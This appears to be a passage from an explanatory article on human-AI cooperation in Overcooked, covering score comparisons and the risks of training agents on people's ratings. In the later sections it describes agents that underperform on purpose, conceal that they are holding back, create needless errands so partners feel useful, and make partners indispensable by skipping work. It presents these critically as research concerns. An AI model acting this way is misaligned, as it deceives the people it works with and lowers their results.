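Every agent scored more with a copy of itself than with people, usually about twice as much or more. The size of the difference isn't surprising, because two copies share the same habits and most of the people were new to the game. Still, a designer who cared only about the score would replace the person with a second copy, even if the person liked the agent.

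However, people play Overcooked for fun, so a team that scores lower than two AIs playing together may still be a complete success if the person enjoys the game. The best-member test matters more in work such as medical diagnosis, where other people depend on the result. The test also can't assess tasks that neither member can do alone, which the 2024 analysis excluded. In Forced Coordination, for example, a single cook would score zero, so any team that delivered one soup would pass.

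### Training agents to earn high ratings

Since people's preferences are informative, a developer might train an agent to maximise them. McKee and colleagues consider this worth investigating but warn of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent trained this way could learn to make people feel useful without making the team any better.

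Suppose an agent scores 60 points while its human partner scores 20. If it slows down, it scores 35 and the person scores 30. The team's total drops from 80 to 65, but the gap between the players drops from 40 to 5. A developer who believes that people like equal scores might train the agent on:

$$R = \text{team score} - w \times \text{score gap}$$

With a $w$ of 0.5, the agent earns 60 by playing at full speed and 62.5 by slowing down, so it learns to slow down, and the team loses 15 points. This happens for any $w$ above about 0.43. If the person were quick enough to collect the targets the agent left, the gap could shrink without any loss to the team. The team loses points when the person is too slow to do so, which is also when the gap is likely to be largest.

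People disliked Bottom-Feeder when it visibly passed over good targets, so training on their ratings would discourage that behaviour, but not waste that people can't see. An agent might take slightly longer routes or arrive just too late, and its partner would enjoy a close game without realising that the agent was holding back.

An agent might also raise people's sense of contribution by leaving them extra errands. Viewers of the videos by Weiss and colleagues agreed more strongly that the human was the most important member of the team when the human spent less time idle. The evidence was moderate (Bayes factor 6.7) and came from observers, but it suggests that people can seem more important when they are busier.

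One alternative is to train agents on a measure of cooperation instead of a rating. In preliminary tests without human players, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive handovers to three training methods. The agents learned to make more of these handovers, while their task scores stayed about the same. An agent could still learn to hand over an onion that it could have carried to the pot faster itself, so the measure also needs checking.

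An agent can make its partner indispensable by not doing part of the job. For example, an Overcooked agent that never serves soup needs a partner who does. It therefore isn't enough to ask whether the team would fail without the person. Developers should compare the team's score with that of a version of the agent that plays at full strength beside an idle partner. If that version scores as much as the team, the person isn't adding any points, even if they feel useful.
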